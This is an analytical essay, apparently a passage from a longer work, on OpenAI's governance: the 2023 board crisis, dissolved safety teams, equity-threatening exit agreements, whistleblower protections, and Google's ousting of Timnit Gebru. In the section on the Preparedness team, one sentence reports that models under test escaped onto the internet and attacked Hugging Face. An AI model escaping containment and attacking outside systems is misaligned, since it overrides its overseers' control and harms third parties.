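The directors did not expect employees to revolt. Sutskever thought they would not "feel strongly either way". According to SemiAnalysis' *Microsoft Swallows OpenAI's Core Team*, by Saturday night most employees had publicly declared their support for Altman, including Murati, whom the board had just made interim chief executive. Altman set up what he called a "sort of government-in-exile" at his house in San Francisco and spent more than twelve hours a day on the phone. Early on Monday, Microsoft announced that it had hired him and Brockman.

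That day, staff sent the directors a letter calling them "incapable of overseeing OpenAI" and threatening to follow Altman to Microsoft unless the board reinstated him and resigned. Fox Business' *OpenAI's employees revolt, threaten to quit unless board reinstates Altman and resigns* reported more than 500 signatures from about 770 employees. Jones's *Sharks are circling OpenAI on the hunt for AI talent* (2023) reported that the number had passed 700 by the evening, which is at least 91 per cent of the company. Sutskever himself signed after staff spent the weekend pressing him to change sides, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023). He later testified that he had wanted to save the company from destruction and had not been worried about his own shares.

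Altman returned. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever lost their board seats. D'Angelo stayed, and Bret Taylor and Larry Summers joined the board.

In a group where members hide their doubts, 91 per cent might sign whether or not they believed in the leader, so interpreting the number requires considering the reasons people gave for signing.

Money was an obvious reason for employees to sign the open letter. Investors had offered to buy their shares at a price that valued OpenAI at $86 billion, and the sale was due to close within two weeks. Shontell (2023), in *The OpenAI saga is far from over*, thought the sale was almost certain to fail unless Altman came back. She also understood that a venture capital firm had helped to draft the letter. One employee told Business Insider that Altman was not the best chief executive but that millions of dollars were at stake. DailyAI's *OpenAI employees confess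 to using open letter as a bargaining chip* (2023) repeats the remark and quotes a former employee who called the threat to join Microsoft "sort of a bluff".

Employees also had good reason to distrust the board, which had dismissed a successful leader without explaining why. Murati asked the directors for a fuller justification. Executives told them that OpenAI would be destroyed if Altman stayed away, and that this would contradict its mission. Toner answered that it would be consistent with the mission, and Sutskever remembers her putting it more bluntly. Her answer is defensible as a reading of a charity's duties, since a charity that exists to make a technology safe might in some circumstances do better to close, but it must have alarmed employees who were worried about their jobs.

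Some people signed because they supported Altman, and others wanted him back despite serious reservations. In testimony for Musk's lawsuit, Murati accused Altman of "creating chaos" and of telling different people opposite things. She had still wanted him to stay because she feared "the company completely blowing up", as Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026) reports.

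Sohail's *Most OpenAI Employees Did Not Want To Work For Microsoft* relays a Business Insider report that some employees felt pressured to sign, but gives no names or details. The growing number of signatures would itself have put pressure on people who held out. When 500 employees had signed, about 270 had not. By the evening fewer than 70 were holding out, their colleagues could work out who they were, and Altman might be back in charge within days. Each new signature also made the share sale less likely to survive without him, which strengthened the financial reason to sign.

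### Was the letter a loyalty test?

If the letter was a loyalty test, it is unclear who set it. Altman held no position at OpenAI that Monday, and there is no documented order to sign from him or any executive. According to The Mendocino Voice (2026), McCauley testified that the directors had heard reports of Altman and Brockman calling employees to say there had been "an evil coup". That would be a loaded description of a lawful vote, but the account is second-hand, and the reported words were not a demand to sign. The letter also had a practical purpose, whereas the pastor who told a young woman to give up college wanted only to see whether she would obey.

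The letter is documented, but the pressure to sign it and any penalty for refusing are alleged. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a safety researcher who did not sign, later lost his job, but he and OpenAI disagree about why. The letter was mainly a bargaining move, and a very effective one. Still, the choice felt much like a loyalty test for an employee who privately agreed with the board, because by Monday evening not signing had become noticeable.

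Employees had made the same threat to OpenAI's leaders in earlier years. In a passage that Zvi quotes, Farrow and Marantz describe a plan to raise money by making governments compete for OpenAI's technology. Brockman says he never meant it seriously. The company dropped the idea after several employees talked about quitting. Page Hedley, who opposed the plan, thought Altman had worried more about losing staff than about the risk of war. Employees who can easily find other work have power over a company's leader, and few members of the churches Enroth described had such power over theirs. In November 2023, OpenAI's employees used that power to defeat the board, the only people whose job was to supervise Altman.

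### The law firm and the trial

In December the new directors hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate. It interviewed dozens of people and reviewed more than 30,000 documents, a far wider inquiry than the one Vinson & Elkins conducted for Enron. According to the summary that OpenAI released in March 2024, the firm found that trust between Altman and the old board had broken down and that the board had accurately stated its reasons for firing him. It also found that the board had acted within its discretion, but without holding a full inquiry or letting Altman answer its concerns. The firm concluded that his conduct "did not mandate removal". OpenAI restored him to the board, elected three more directors and set up an anonymous whistleblower hotline.

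That conclusion leaves open whether the board had good reason to dismiss Altman, since a board may dismiss a chief executive for conduct that does not require it to. The summary also does not establish that he had been candid, and OpenAI did not publish a full report. Altman told Farrow and Marantz that he believed every director who joined after his return had received an oral briefing. A person with direct knowledge called this "an absolute, outright lie". Toner and McCauley responded to the review by repeating what they had told the investigators. Techlife News' *OpenAI has full confidence in CEO Sam Altman after investigation* (2024) quotes them as saying that "deception, manipulation, and resistance to thorough oversight should be unacceptable".

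WilmerHale also found that worries about product safety or the pace of development had not caused the dismissal, although people often describe the crisis as a fight between safety and profit. The directors' complaint was about Altman's honesty, and some of what he allegedly concealed or misdescribed concerned safety reviews. The evidence about those reviews is limited. Musk's lawyers contended that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a review and had falsely said that none was needed. Sutskever had raised the matter in his memo, but he admitted in his deposition that he didn't know whether the review had taken place.

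Musk's case reached a jury in Oakland, California, in the spring of 2026. Musk, who runs a competing AI company, wanted Altman removed. His lawyer reminded Altman that Sutskever, Murati, Toner and McCauley had all testified that Altman had lied to or misled them. Altman disagreed with all four (The Mendocino Voice). He called himself "an honest and trustworthy businessperson" (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026), spoke of "misunderstandings", and told the court, "I was not trying to deceive the board" (ABC7 News, *Musk v. Altman live updates*). The jury took two hours to reject Musk's claims because he had sued too late, and it did not rule on their merits (Fortune, 2026).

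Four witnesses under oath are more persuasive than a few anonymous former employees, but these four were not independent. Sutskever got most of his material from Murati, and the other directors got much of theirs from Sutskever. Murati and Sutskever have also since founded AI companies. But Sutskever told the court that he still owned about $7 billion of OpenAI, as Republic World reported, and he believed that OpenAI was probably paying his lawyers, so he had a great deal to lose by damaging the company. Toner and McCauley could also speak from their own experience about what the board had not heard. The claim that Altman misled his directors remains an allegation, which he denies, but the testimony supporting it is unusually good.

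### Four safety teams in three years

In July 2023, four months before the crisis, OpenAI created a team called Superalignment to work out how people could control AI systems more intelligent than themselves. Sutskever led it with Jan Leike, a safety researcher. OpenAI promised the team 20 per cent of the computing power it had secured by then. Leike later described the promise to Farrow and Marantz as "a pretty effective retention tool".

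Four people who had worked on the Superalignment team or closely with it said it received between 1 and 2 per cent of OpenAI's computing power, and a researcher said most of this was on the oldest machines. These figures can't be compared directly with the 20 per cent OpenAI had promised, because the promise was a share of what the company had by mid-2023 and its supply kept growing. Even so, 2 per cent of the later total would have met the promise only if that supply had grown tenfold. Leike complained to Murati, who reportedly told him to stop pressing because the commitment had never been realistic. OpenAI disputes that it reserved better hardware for profitable work.

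Leike resigned in May 2024 and wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". Sutskever also left that month, but he said in his deposition that he left because he had "a big new vision" that suited a new company better. OpenAI then dissolved the team.

OpenAI's AGI Readiness team advised on whether the company and the world were prepared for artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people across most kinds of work. Its leader, Miles Brundage, resigned in October 2024, partly over limits on what he could publish, and OpenAI broke up the team. Rosie Campbell, a team member, told the Oakland jury that the company had let them look for other jobs inside OpenAI. She found none that would let her continue the work, so she left. TNW's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again* reports that the Mission Alignment team lasted sixteen months before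 OpenAI disbanded it in February 2026 and made its leader, Joshua Achiam, "chief futurist". Achiam has since left OpenAI.

Accounts differ on whether OpenAI dissolved its Preparedness team, which assessed new models for catastrophic risks. In August 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team at the end of July, weeks after models under test had escaped onto the internet and attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. OpenAI replied, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," and said that research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all reported to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026), which includes the denial, notes that neither side disputes this division of the work.

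The disagreement is thus mostly about whether a team still exists when responsibility for its subjects has been divided. OpenAI had described a similar arrangement in April 2025, when a spokesperson told the newsletter Obsolete that several teams now shared the preparedness work. By then the company had reassigned one head of Preparedness, Aleksander Mądry, and his successor, Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, had stepped down to do hands-on technical work elsewhere in OpenAI. Quiñonero Candela said he had wanted to make the move. OpenAI hired a new head, Dylan Scandinaro, from Anthropic in February 2026, but about five months later he moved to research on AI systems that improve themselves.

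### Losing a voice without losing a job

Don Barnett had to expel the elders who questioned him, but a company can get a similar result by changing who reports to whom, perhaps without intending to.

Suppose twelve people on a safety team think a launch should wait. Their manager can take this to the executives as the team's view, and somebody has to answer it. If the company instead moves those twelve people into six product teams of thirty, each team has two doubters and twenty-eight colleagues who mostly want to ship. All twelve keep their salaries and can still object, but they now do so separately, to managers whose own success depends on the launch. The executives may never learn that twelve people had the same concern. Those who took the job to do the old work may then resign, as Campbell did, without the company having penalised anyone.

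Reorganisation can also make promises harder to trace. A former employee told Obsolete that information about safety procedures was so divided that the employee "could never really tell what we had promised", or whether anyone had kept those promises.

OpenAI has a serious argument for moving safety work out of separate teams. When it put safety and research under one executive in July 2026, its chief research officer, Mark Chen, told staff that safety work needed "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models and launches. A separate team often sees a model late, when a delay costs most, and engineers can learn to treat its warnings as someone else's responsibility. A biologist who works alongside the people training the model may notice a danger months sooner. In early August, after the reported break-up of Preparedness, OpenAI slowed the development of a model whose hacking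 abilities had reached the company's own critical threshold, so spreading the work out had not stopped it from acting on a warning.

The embedded staff's ability to win an argument matters more than their place in the organization. A safety specialist who reports to a product manager might discover a problem earlier but have less chance of delaying the product. It would help to know how often such specialists delayed launches their own managers wanted, before and after the changes.

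The ends of Superalignment, AGI Readiness and Mission Alignment are documented, and the fate of Preparedness is disputed. The claim that OpenAI reorganised any of these teams to silence people is at most an allegation. Other parts of the company have changed too. Twelve executives left in the first eight months of 2026, and OpenAI closed its video application, Sora. Nobody can tell whether OpenAI singles out safety teams without knowing how often it breaks up other teams. The broken promise of computing power is stronger evidence against the company than the reorganisations, if the four people's figures are right, because Leike reportedly complained through the proper channel and got nothing.

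### Who can overrule Altman now

The record of November 2023 shows that OpenAI's board, the only body entitled to dismiss Altman, did so but could not make the decision last, and lost three of its four members. Altman still answered to others, since Microsoft, the investors or the staff could each have made his return much harder by accepting the decision. But none of them had a duty to put safety first, and all of them stood to lose money without him.

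The board's records are also in dispute. Farrow and Marantz reported that Holden Karnofsky, a former director, voted against creating OpenAI's profit-making arm, and that the minutes recorded an abstention after a lawyer warned that a dissent might invite investigation. OpenAI responded by citing those minutes and employees who remember him abstaining. The employees' memories are some evidence for OpenAI's account, but the minutes can't settle the question because their accuracy is disputed. Karnofsky is also related by marriage to the head of Anthropic, so he is not a neutral witness.

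OpenAI has since added two layers of safety oversight. In May 2024 it formed the Safety and Security Committee, which makes recommendations to the full board. Altman sat on the committee at first, but by September he had left and Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, had become its chair. Below the committee, a Safety Advisory Group of employees judges what precautions a model needs. When OpenAI described the group's role in April 2025, it did not name the members, though it did tell Obsolete who the chair was.

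Separating the supervisor from the person supervised is an improvement. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, Delaware's attorney general announced that the committee would be able to halt the release of a model. But Farrow and Marantz reported that all but one of the directors of the charity, now called the OpenAI Foundation, also sit on the board of the company it is meant to oversee.

The committee therefore has formal authority, as the old board did in 2023, but its power in practice is not established. The slowdown of August 2026 might have settled the question, but OpenAI did not say who made that decision. If the committee imposed the slowdown on a reluctant Altman, it can stop him. If he ordered it himself, it may have been a good decision, but it does not show that the committee can overrule him.

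## OpenAI's exit agreements and the threat to vested equity

Until May 2024, an OpenAI employee who resigned over a safety disagreement and told the public why could have lost most of what she owned. OpenAI pays its staff partly in units, which work much like shares, and it asked departing employees to promise never to disparage the company. If they refused, they risked losing their vested units, which they had already earned. They also had to keep the terms secret, so hardly anyone outside the company knew about them until the journalist Kelsey Piper described them in Vox on 17 May.

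### What people had to sign

The best evidence is a letter and a contract titled "General Release" that OpenAI (2024) gave an employee who had resigned. In the letter, OpenAI told the employee to sign a release of claims within sixty days "in order to retain such Units". But the contract became void unless the employee signed it within seven days.

Much of the contract was a waiver of legal claims, including claims for retaliation and whistleblowing. Employers often ask for such a waiver but usually pay severance in exchange. OpenAI offered only the units the employee had already earned. The employee also agreed not to make disparaging or derogatory statements about OpenAI to anyone, "in a manner reasonably calculated to harm OpenAI's reputation". The promise had no end date and covered accurate criticism as well as false.

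She had to keep the terms confidential "now and forever". She could tell her lawyer, accountant, tax adviser, spouse or partner, parents and children, but she was liable if any of them talked. In a passage that the programmer Simon Willison quotes, Piper wrote that even acknowledging the agreement broke it. Strictly, the secrecy clause covered the contract's terms and not its existence, but anyone who explained that she wasn't allowed to criticise OpenAI would have disclosed a term. If OpenAI proved a breach, it could take back the units and recover its legal fees. Most disputes had to go to private arbitration, where other former employees would not hear of them.

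OpenAI pressed departing employees to sign quickly. According to Vox, when one asked for another week to review the papers, a company representative replied that OpenAI required a signature within seven days. Another, who wanted two more weeks, was told that not signing "could impact your equity". Zvi, who went through the documents in *OpenAI Fallout* (2024), thinks OpenAI always extended the deadline when someone insisted. Departing employees could not have known that, because those who left before them had promised not to discuss it.

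Lawyers disagreed about how unusual OpenAI's terms were. One who drafts such agreements told Zvi that employees who receive equity should expect a non-disparagement clause, and would have been surprised if Anthropic had none. (Some of Anthropic's severance agreements did contain one.) But the same lawyer thought seven days was far too short, and did not accept that a "release of claims" could include a lifelong ban on criticism. Chambord Benton-Hayes, a California employment lawyer, told Vox that threatening equity that had already vested was "egregious and unusual".

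### Cancelling units and blocking sales

The units belonged to a holding company, Aestas Management Company, whose founding documents gave OpenAI wider powers than those mentioned in the exit letter. Former employees would lose their vested units if they did not sign a general release within sixty days. OpenAI could also reduce to zero the vested units of anyone it had dismissed, at its "sole and absolute discretion", and could decide who took part in share sales.

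Threatening to block sales of equity was nearly as powerful as threatening to cancel it. OpenAI's shares did not trade on a stock exchange, so employees could sell their units only in tender offers, which the company arranged from time to time. After one former employee declined to sign and consulted a lawyer, OpenAI stopped threatening to cancel his units and wrote that he could not take part in future tender offers unless he signed. He would have kept his units with no way to sell them, and OpenAI could still have said truthfully that it had never taken back anyone's equity.

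When Vox asked about this tactic, OpenAI replied that former employees had historically been able to sell "at the same price regardless of where they work". This reply addressed only price, but Fortune (2024) reported that earlier sales had made it harder for former employees to take part and had penalised those who joined competitors.

### What Altman knew

Diane Yoon, the head of personnel, and Jason Kwon, then general counsel, signed the exit letter, and Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, signed the release. Sam Altman had signed the holding company's documents on 10 April 2023, and all three signatures on the page were his.

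On 18 May 2024, the day after Piper's first article, Altman wrote that OpenAI had never clawed back vested equity and never would. He said he should have known about the provision but had not, and that this was one of the few times he had been "genuinely embarrassed" running the company. Kwon told staff that the provision dated from 2019 and that his team had noticed it about a month earlier.

Altman may have signed without reading closely, as chief executives often do with long legal documents. Zvi finds this implausible, because a power to confiscate vested equity is too unusual for lawyers to insert without telling the person in charge. Vox asked OpenAI how the clauses could have got there without Altman's knowledge and did not get a direct answer. That he knew about them remains an allegation, although his signature is documented. It is harder for the company to explain why it was probably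 still using the threat after Kwon's team had noticed it. Piper had an exit document, signed by Lightcap on 29 April, that contained the same kind of language.

### Kokotajlo's $1.7 million

Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecast AI progress for OpenAI's governance team, resigned in April 2024 because he had "lost confidence that OpenAI will behave responsibly". He refused to sign the exit agreement. He told the New York Times, in an article reprinted by the NZ Herald, that his vested equity was worth roughly $1.7 million. TIME's *Daniel Kokotajlo* puts it at about $2 million. In a LessWrong discussion started by the user simeon_c, Kokotajlo estimated that the equity made up about 85 per cent of his family's net worth. If that estimate and the $1.7 million figure are right, the family's net worth was about $2 million, of which about $300,000 would have remained without the equity.

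By refusing, he kept the right to criticise OpenAI, to sue it, and to tell people what it had asked him to sign. He still owed OpenAI the duty of confidentiality he had accepted when he joined. Someone in his position who signed would have given up all three rights to keep money they had already earned.

If such a signer later wants to publish a critical article and thinks there is a one in twenty chance that OpenAI would respond by taking her units, her expected loss is 5 per cent of $1.7 million, or $85,000, before legal fees. Even at one in a hundred, it is $17,000. She would be risking nearly everything her family owned for an article that would mostly benefit other people, so she might sensibly stay silent even though she expects OpenAI to leave her units alone.

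Altman's statement that OpenAI never took anyone's equity is therefore a weak defence, because a company has no need to carry out a threat if everyone complies. Cases in which people defied OpenAI and kept their units would be better evidence of restraint. OpenAI said it had left equity alone "even when people didn't sign the departure documents", but it did not say how many such cases there were. Kokotajlo's case did not test the threat, because he had resigned in April and his sixty days had not run out when Piper's article appeared.

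Zvi believes that everyone who left OpenAI before Kokotajlo signed the exit agreement. Anyone leaving in those years would have seen former colleagues who apparently had no complaints, and who were contractually barred from explaining their silence. In the churches Enroth described, by contrast, members hid their doubts because they feared a friend would report them.

One reader of Zvi's post attributed the signing to greed. Another objected that few people would pay millions of dollars for the right to post criticism that hardly anyone would read. The second explanation is more persuasive, so signing reveals little about what a person thought of OpenAI. Zvi also suggests that Altman's dismissal in November 2023 might have lasted if former employees had been free to speak. That seems doubtful, since the people who reversed it were employees at the time and had a share sale to protect.

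### Six days in May

OpenAI wrote to its former employees on 23 May, six days after the first article. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reports that the company told them it had not cancelled any vested units and would not do so, whether or not they had signed the exit agreement. OpenAI also dropped the non-disparagement clause from its standard exit papers and released people who had already accepted it, "unless the nondisparagement provision was mutual". Kwon apologised for "the distress this has caused great people who have worked hard for us".

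A provision is mutual when the company has also promised not to disparage the employee. Senior people are the most likely to have negotiated such a promise, so the exception for mutual provisions may have left some of the best-informed critics bound. Zvi doubted that the message was legally binding, because OpenAI had not signed new agreements and had said only that it did not intend to enforce the old ones. A court might still hold a company to a promise that people had relied on.

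The release also left the secrecy clause unclear. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* includes an account from a former employee who was free to criticise the company but thought they still could not reveal that the ban on criticism had ever existed. They wrote to the personnel department for permission and got it, but others may never have asked.

In June, OpenAI told employees that current and former staff could take part equally in its annual tender offers. That removed much of the remaining financial threat, although the company could presumably change this policy again.

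### The right to warn

On 4 June 2024, thirteen people published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven were current or former employees of OpenAI, including Kokotajlo and the research engineer William Saunders. The other two were a current and a former employee of Google DeepMind, Google's main AI laboratory. All four current OpenAI employees signed anonymously because, according to Kokotajlo, they feared retaliation.

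Ordinary whistleblower law mainly protects people who report illegal acts, the signers argued, and many of the risks that worried them broke no law. They asked AI companies to accept four principles:

1. Companies would not make or enforce agreements against risk-related criticism, or punish it by interfering with vested money.
2. They would provide an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, with regulators and with an independent expert organisation.
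3. They would let current and former staff discuss risks in public, as long as trade secrets stayed protected.
4. They would not retaliate against people who published confidential information about risks after other channels had failed.

A company has most reason to resist the fourth principle, because it would let the employee judge when the other channels had failed. The signers softened it by agreeing that people should first try an adequate anonymous process, once one existed. Saunders, in *My Perspective On "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence"*, also separates trade secrets, which would help a competitor copy a system, from other confidential information, such as internal discussions. This distinction makes the demand more reasonable, but an account of how a model became dangerous could easily contain both kinds of information.

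Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* criticized the letter's signers for calling OpenAI reckless without offering many details. Confidentiality partly explains the lack of detail. Kokotajlo did make one specific charge to the New York Times, that Microsoft had run tests in India without safety approval. Microsoft's spokesman disputed it at the time and said the tests had not used OpenAI's models. Both claims could be checked, but a former employee who had signed the old exit agreement would have risked her equity by making such a charge. OpenAI responded to the letter by agreeing that "rigorous debate is crucial" and pointing to its anonymous hotline.

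### The complaint to the SEC

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) enforces the laws on shares and other investments. Its Rule 21F-17(a) prohibits actions that impede people from telling SEC staff about a possible breach of those laws. Merely threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement can violate the rule.

Lawyers for one or more anonymous whistleblowers asked the SEC on 1 July 2024 to investigate OpenAI under the agency's whistleblower rules, as Associated Press' *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate the company's non-disclosure agreements with employees* reported. The request leaked within two weeks. Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto, the law firm behind it, described four violations in *Leaked SEC Whistleblower Complaint Challenges OpenAI on Illegal Non-Disclosure Agreements* (2024). It said that OpenAI's non-disparagement clauses made no exception for reports to the SEC,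 and that employees needed the company's consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities, had to keep the agreements secret, and had to give up the rewards Congress created for whistleblowers. The firm wanted the SEC to inspect every OpenAI contract with a nondisclosure term, fine the company for each improper agreement, and make it tell all past and current employees about the violations and their right to report.

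The exit contract weakens the first two charges, at least for this document, because OpenAI stated in the fifth paragraph that nothing in the agreement stopped the employee from giving information to any state or federal agency. The complaint covered other agreements too, however. The contract gives more support to the charge about rewards. The employee waived any money that might come from a claim an agency pursued on her behalf, and a second clause repeated the waiver for anyone who took part in an agency's investigation. An employee could therefore report OpenAI but might have nothing to live on if she lost her career for it.

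Senator Charles Grassley (2024) wrote to Altman on 1 August, asking for the revised agreements, a list of every employee request since 2023 to disclose information to federal authorities, and the number of SEC investigations into the company. He asked for answers by 15 August.

No public record shows what came of the complaint. The SEC generally keeps such cases confidential unless it brings charges, so it may have closed the matter, left it open or never investigated. It still enforces the rule, but with smaller fines. According to Morrison Foerster's *Top 5 SEC Enforcement Developments for May 2026* (2026), the shoe retailer Foot Locker agreed to pay $148,000 over agreements with 148 former employees, or $1,000 each. Like OpenAI's waiver, the offending provision concerned action an agency took on a former employee's behalf. At that rate, OpenAI would owe $500,000 if 500 people had signed,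 less than a third of what Kokotajlo alone stood to lose. A fine that small would not deter a company from silencing people with as much to lose as he had.

### OpenAI's terms in 2026

OpenAI was the first leading AI developer to publish its whistleblowing policy, in October 2024. OpenAI (2026) adopted the current, much longer version on 12 January 2026. It lets staff report to regulators, the police or Congress without telling the company first. It also forbids retaliation, including subtle forms such as deliberately isolating someone. Staff can raise AI safety concerns through a separate route, the Compliance team, which may take the concerns to senior executives or to the board's Safety and Security Committee.

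OpenAI has largely met the first principle of the June 2024 letter and part of the second. OpenAI has an anonymous reporting line, but its own staff run it, and no independent expert organisation receives the reports. The Compliance team can also close a safety concern by finding that the right people are already making the decision, a step that OpenAI says is not a formal investigation. The company has mostly not met the third and fourth principles. It counts unauthorised disclosure to the media as misconduct. OpenAI (2026) added in its announcement that confidentiality agreements still bar former employees from revealing trade secrets, except in reports that the law protects.

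AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) called this the most comprehensive policy of any leading AI company. AIWI, a nonprofit that advises AI whistleblowers, had reviewed the older version and found that the new one at least partly addressed eight of its thirteen recommendations. It still found no way to appeal an outcome, and nothing that made the promise against retaliation legally enforceable beyond what statutes already require. AIWI also warned that raising concerns internally may increase the risk of retaliation, citing research in which internal whistleblowers made up over 90 per cent of retaliation cases. That figure doesn't show that internal reporting is riskier, because most whistleblowers may report internally first.

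The policy has a more basic gap on the exit test, because it covers employees, contractors and others who work for OpenAI but includes former employees only in the European Union, where the law requires it. It also does not mention equity or share sales. People who leave therefore depend on the promises OpenAI made in May and June 2024.

### Compared with Enroth's painful exit

The closest parallel in Enroth's book is a set of written instructions that a fundamentalist group in California gave to members who wanted to leave. They could discuss leaving only with a husband or wife, and OpenAI's list of permitted confidants was not much longer. Both organisations kept people from getting advice when they most needed it. But the group drew out the decision for months in the hope that the member would stay, while OpenAI allowed a week and did not try to keep anyone.

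OpenAI's contract penalised people for speaking out after they left. An engineer who had no wish to criticise anyone lost nothing she valued by signing. By contrast, Paul and MaryAnn Hasting lost their house, jobs and retirement savings when they left River of Life, and keeping quiet about the group would not have brought these back. In Hirschman's terms, a person who gives up on voice inside an organisation can usually exit and then use her voice outside. OpenAI let people exit but penalised them for using their voice afterwards, which affected safety staff more than most because they were the most likely to have something to warn about.

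OpenAI's own contracts and apology are the evidence against it on the exit test for the years before May 2024. Publicity worked so quickly partly because every current employee with vested units had learned that the company might be able to take them. Vox's sources described a firestorm inside OpenAI. A developer that competes for scarce researchers may lose them if they doubt that their pay is theirs, whereas a church that denounced its former members had no such worry about those who remained. OpenAI could also remove most of the threat with one message, because the money was still there. If Don Barnett had withdrawn his instruction to hang up on expelled members, that would not have restored the friendships it had ended.

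## Google and OpenAI: company control over what researchers publish

OpenAI's exit contracts restricted former employees. AI companies also control what their current researchers publish, usually by requiring them to get each paper approved before submitting it to a journal or conference. Most of these reviews are probably routine, and they don't depend on a charismatic leader. But a company can also use them to block a finding it dislikes without accusing the author of disloyalty. Google's dispute with Timnit Gebru in 2020 is the best-known example.

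### The "Stochastic Parrots" paper

Gebru and Margaret Mitchell led Google's Ethical AI team. Gebru was known for a 2018 study that found facial recognition misidentified dark-skinned women up to 35 per cent of the time but made very few mistakes with white men. In 2020 she, several colleagues and Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, wrote the paper "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots: Can Language Models Be Too Big?"

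The paper surveyed known problems with large language models, which learn from enormous collections of text to predict likely words. ChatGPT later made this kind of system famous. According to VentureBeat, which obtained a draft, the paper discussed who benefits from these models, who is harmed, and whether a model can be too big.

"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" argued that developers were collecting more text than anyone could read, so nobody could say what prejudices it contained. It also argued that collecting more from the internet would not help, because the people who post most are not a fair sample of humanity. Columbia Journalism Review quotes its conclusion that "a methodology that relies on datasets too large to document is inherently risky." The paper also discussed the environmental impact of training. It used "stochastic parrot" to mean a system that strings words together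 by probability without knowing what they mean, so that readers may mistake fluency for understanding.

Jeff Dean, Google's head of research, had encouraged Gebru to think about the disadvantages of language models. But Google was already using its own language model to help run its search engine.

### An order to withdraw

*What Really Happened When Google Ousted Timnit Gebru* (Simonite, 2021) reconstructs the dispute, partly from Gebru's memory and notes. The paper had passed internal review and been submitted to a conference when an executive, Megan Kacholia, called Gebru to a video meeting in late November. Kacholia told Gebru to retract the paper or remove her own name and those of several team members by 27 November, the day after Thanksgiving.

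Kacholia gave Gebru's manager, Samy Bengio, a document listing the paper's faults, but told him to read it to her and not to send it. By Gebru's account, the listed faults included treating topics "casually" and being too bleak, and the document included a claim that Google had designed its own uses of language models to avoid the problems. It contained no specific edits. Gebru wrote a six-page reply and asked how she could revise the paper. Kacholia then emailed asking for confirmation that the authors would withdraw the paper or remove its connection to Google.

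On 1 December Gebru sent two emails. In one, she told Kacholia that she would take her name off the paper if Google explained who had reviewed it and how, and set up a more open process for future research. Otherwise she would leave, once she had made sure her team would cope. The other went to a list for women at Google Brain, the company's main AI laboratory. In it she accused Google of "silencing marginalized voices" and told colleagues to stop writing documents about diversity because they made no difference.

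Kacholia answered the next day. She wrote that Google respected Gebru's decision and was "accepting your resignation", as quoted in Screenshot Media's *Leading AI ethics researcher Timnit Gebru has been fired from Google. Why?* She added that Gebru's employment should end sooner than Gebru's email indicated, because parts of the message to the list were "inconsistent with the expectations of a Google manager".

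### Resigned or dismissed

Google maintains that Gebru resigned. Information Age reported that she wrote on Twitter, "I hadn't resigned." She said she had asked for conditions and planned to respond after her holiday. According to Vice, Bengio knew of no resignation.

In substance, Google dismissed Gebru. Its account that it accepted her resignation has some basis, since she had written that she would leave if it refused her conditions. But she had offered to agree on a last day, and Google chose an immediate one and gave her conduct as the reason, which an employer merely accepting a resignation would not need to do.

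Google's reasons are harder to establish. Platformer's *The withering email that got an ethical AI researcher fired at Google* prints Gebru's message to the list and Dean's explanation to staff. Dean wrote that the authors had shared the paper one day before the deadline, although review takes two weeks, and had submitted it to the conference before the reviewers responded. He said the reviewers then found that it left out research on more efficient models and on ways to reduce bias. He added that Google had approved dozens of papers by Gebru and her colleagues. He also objected to her demand for the name of everyone consulted, and to her email telling hundreds of staff to stop work on diversity.

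Parts of this defence are strong. Scientific journals keep reviewers anonymous too, and many employers would discipline a manager who sent such an email. But journals give authors the reviewers' written comments and usually let them reply. Gebru also said that she told public relations and policy staff about the paper before writing it, and that for two months they only asked for updates. Both accounts may be true, since she could have told them early and still delivered the finished text late.

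By 4 December more than 1,400 people, nearly 600 of them from Google, had signed a protest letter, according to Fortune (2020). Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, promised to look into Gebru's departure and wrote that Google must accept responsibility for losing a talented Black woman who "left Google unhappily". Gebru replied that he had not apologised for what the company had done to her.

### Secrets, quality and embarrassment

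A company may stop a paper to protect a trade secret, to maintain the quality of research published under its name, or to avoid embarrassment. Whatever the reason, outsiders see only that the paper was not published and, often, a polite statement about quality.

A need for secrecy can't explain Google's order to Gebru, because Kacholia would have allowed the paper to appear without the names of Google's staff. Removing the names would have left any secrets or scientific mistakes in the text, although readers would no longer have blamed Google for the mistakes.

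Dean's criticisms were the kind that authors normally answer by adding references. When Gebru asked how to revise the paper, Google repeated its order. The conference later published the paper, and Language Log's *Stochastic parrots* lists one of its authors as "Shmargaret Shmitchell", an obvious pseudonym for Margaret Mitchell. The authors may have improved the draft before publication, but Simonite found that many researchers who read the disputed version thought it unremarkable. Google's main motive was most likely to avoid embarrassment, though this is an inference from the complaint that the paper was too bleak.

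The company's own review records would be better evidence. Reviewers who object that a paper reveals trade secrets should identify the passages, and drop the objection once the author cuts them or competitors learn the same thing. Reviewers who object to a paper's quality should object equally to a flattering paper with the same faults. This comparison is necessary because a biased review can consist entirely of true criticisms, if reviewers look harder for mistakes in conclusions they dislike. Google could also have replaced its name in the paper with another company's and given that version to new reviewers, whose approval would have shown that quality was not the problem.

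Google had separated some of these motives in its procedures. In June 2020, according to Dave and Dastin, two Reuters reporters, it began an additional review of "sensitive topics". Insurance Journal's *Google Adds Extra Scrutiny of Its Scientists’ Research on ‘Sensitive Topics’* (2020) lists topics including China, the oil industry, location data, self-driving vehicles and bias in Google's own services. The standard review already covered trade secrets, so the new one had some other purpose. Google's page for research staff warned that harmless-looking projects could raise "ethical, reputational, regulatory or legal issues".

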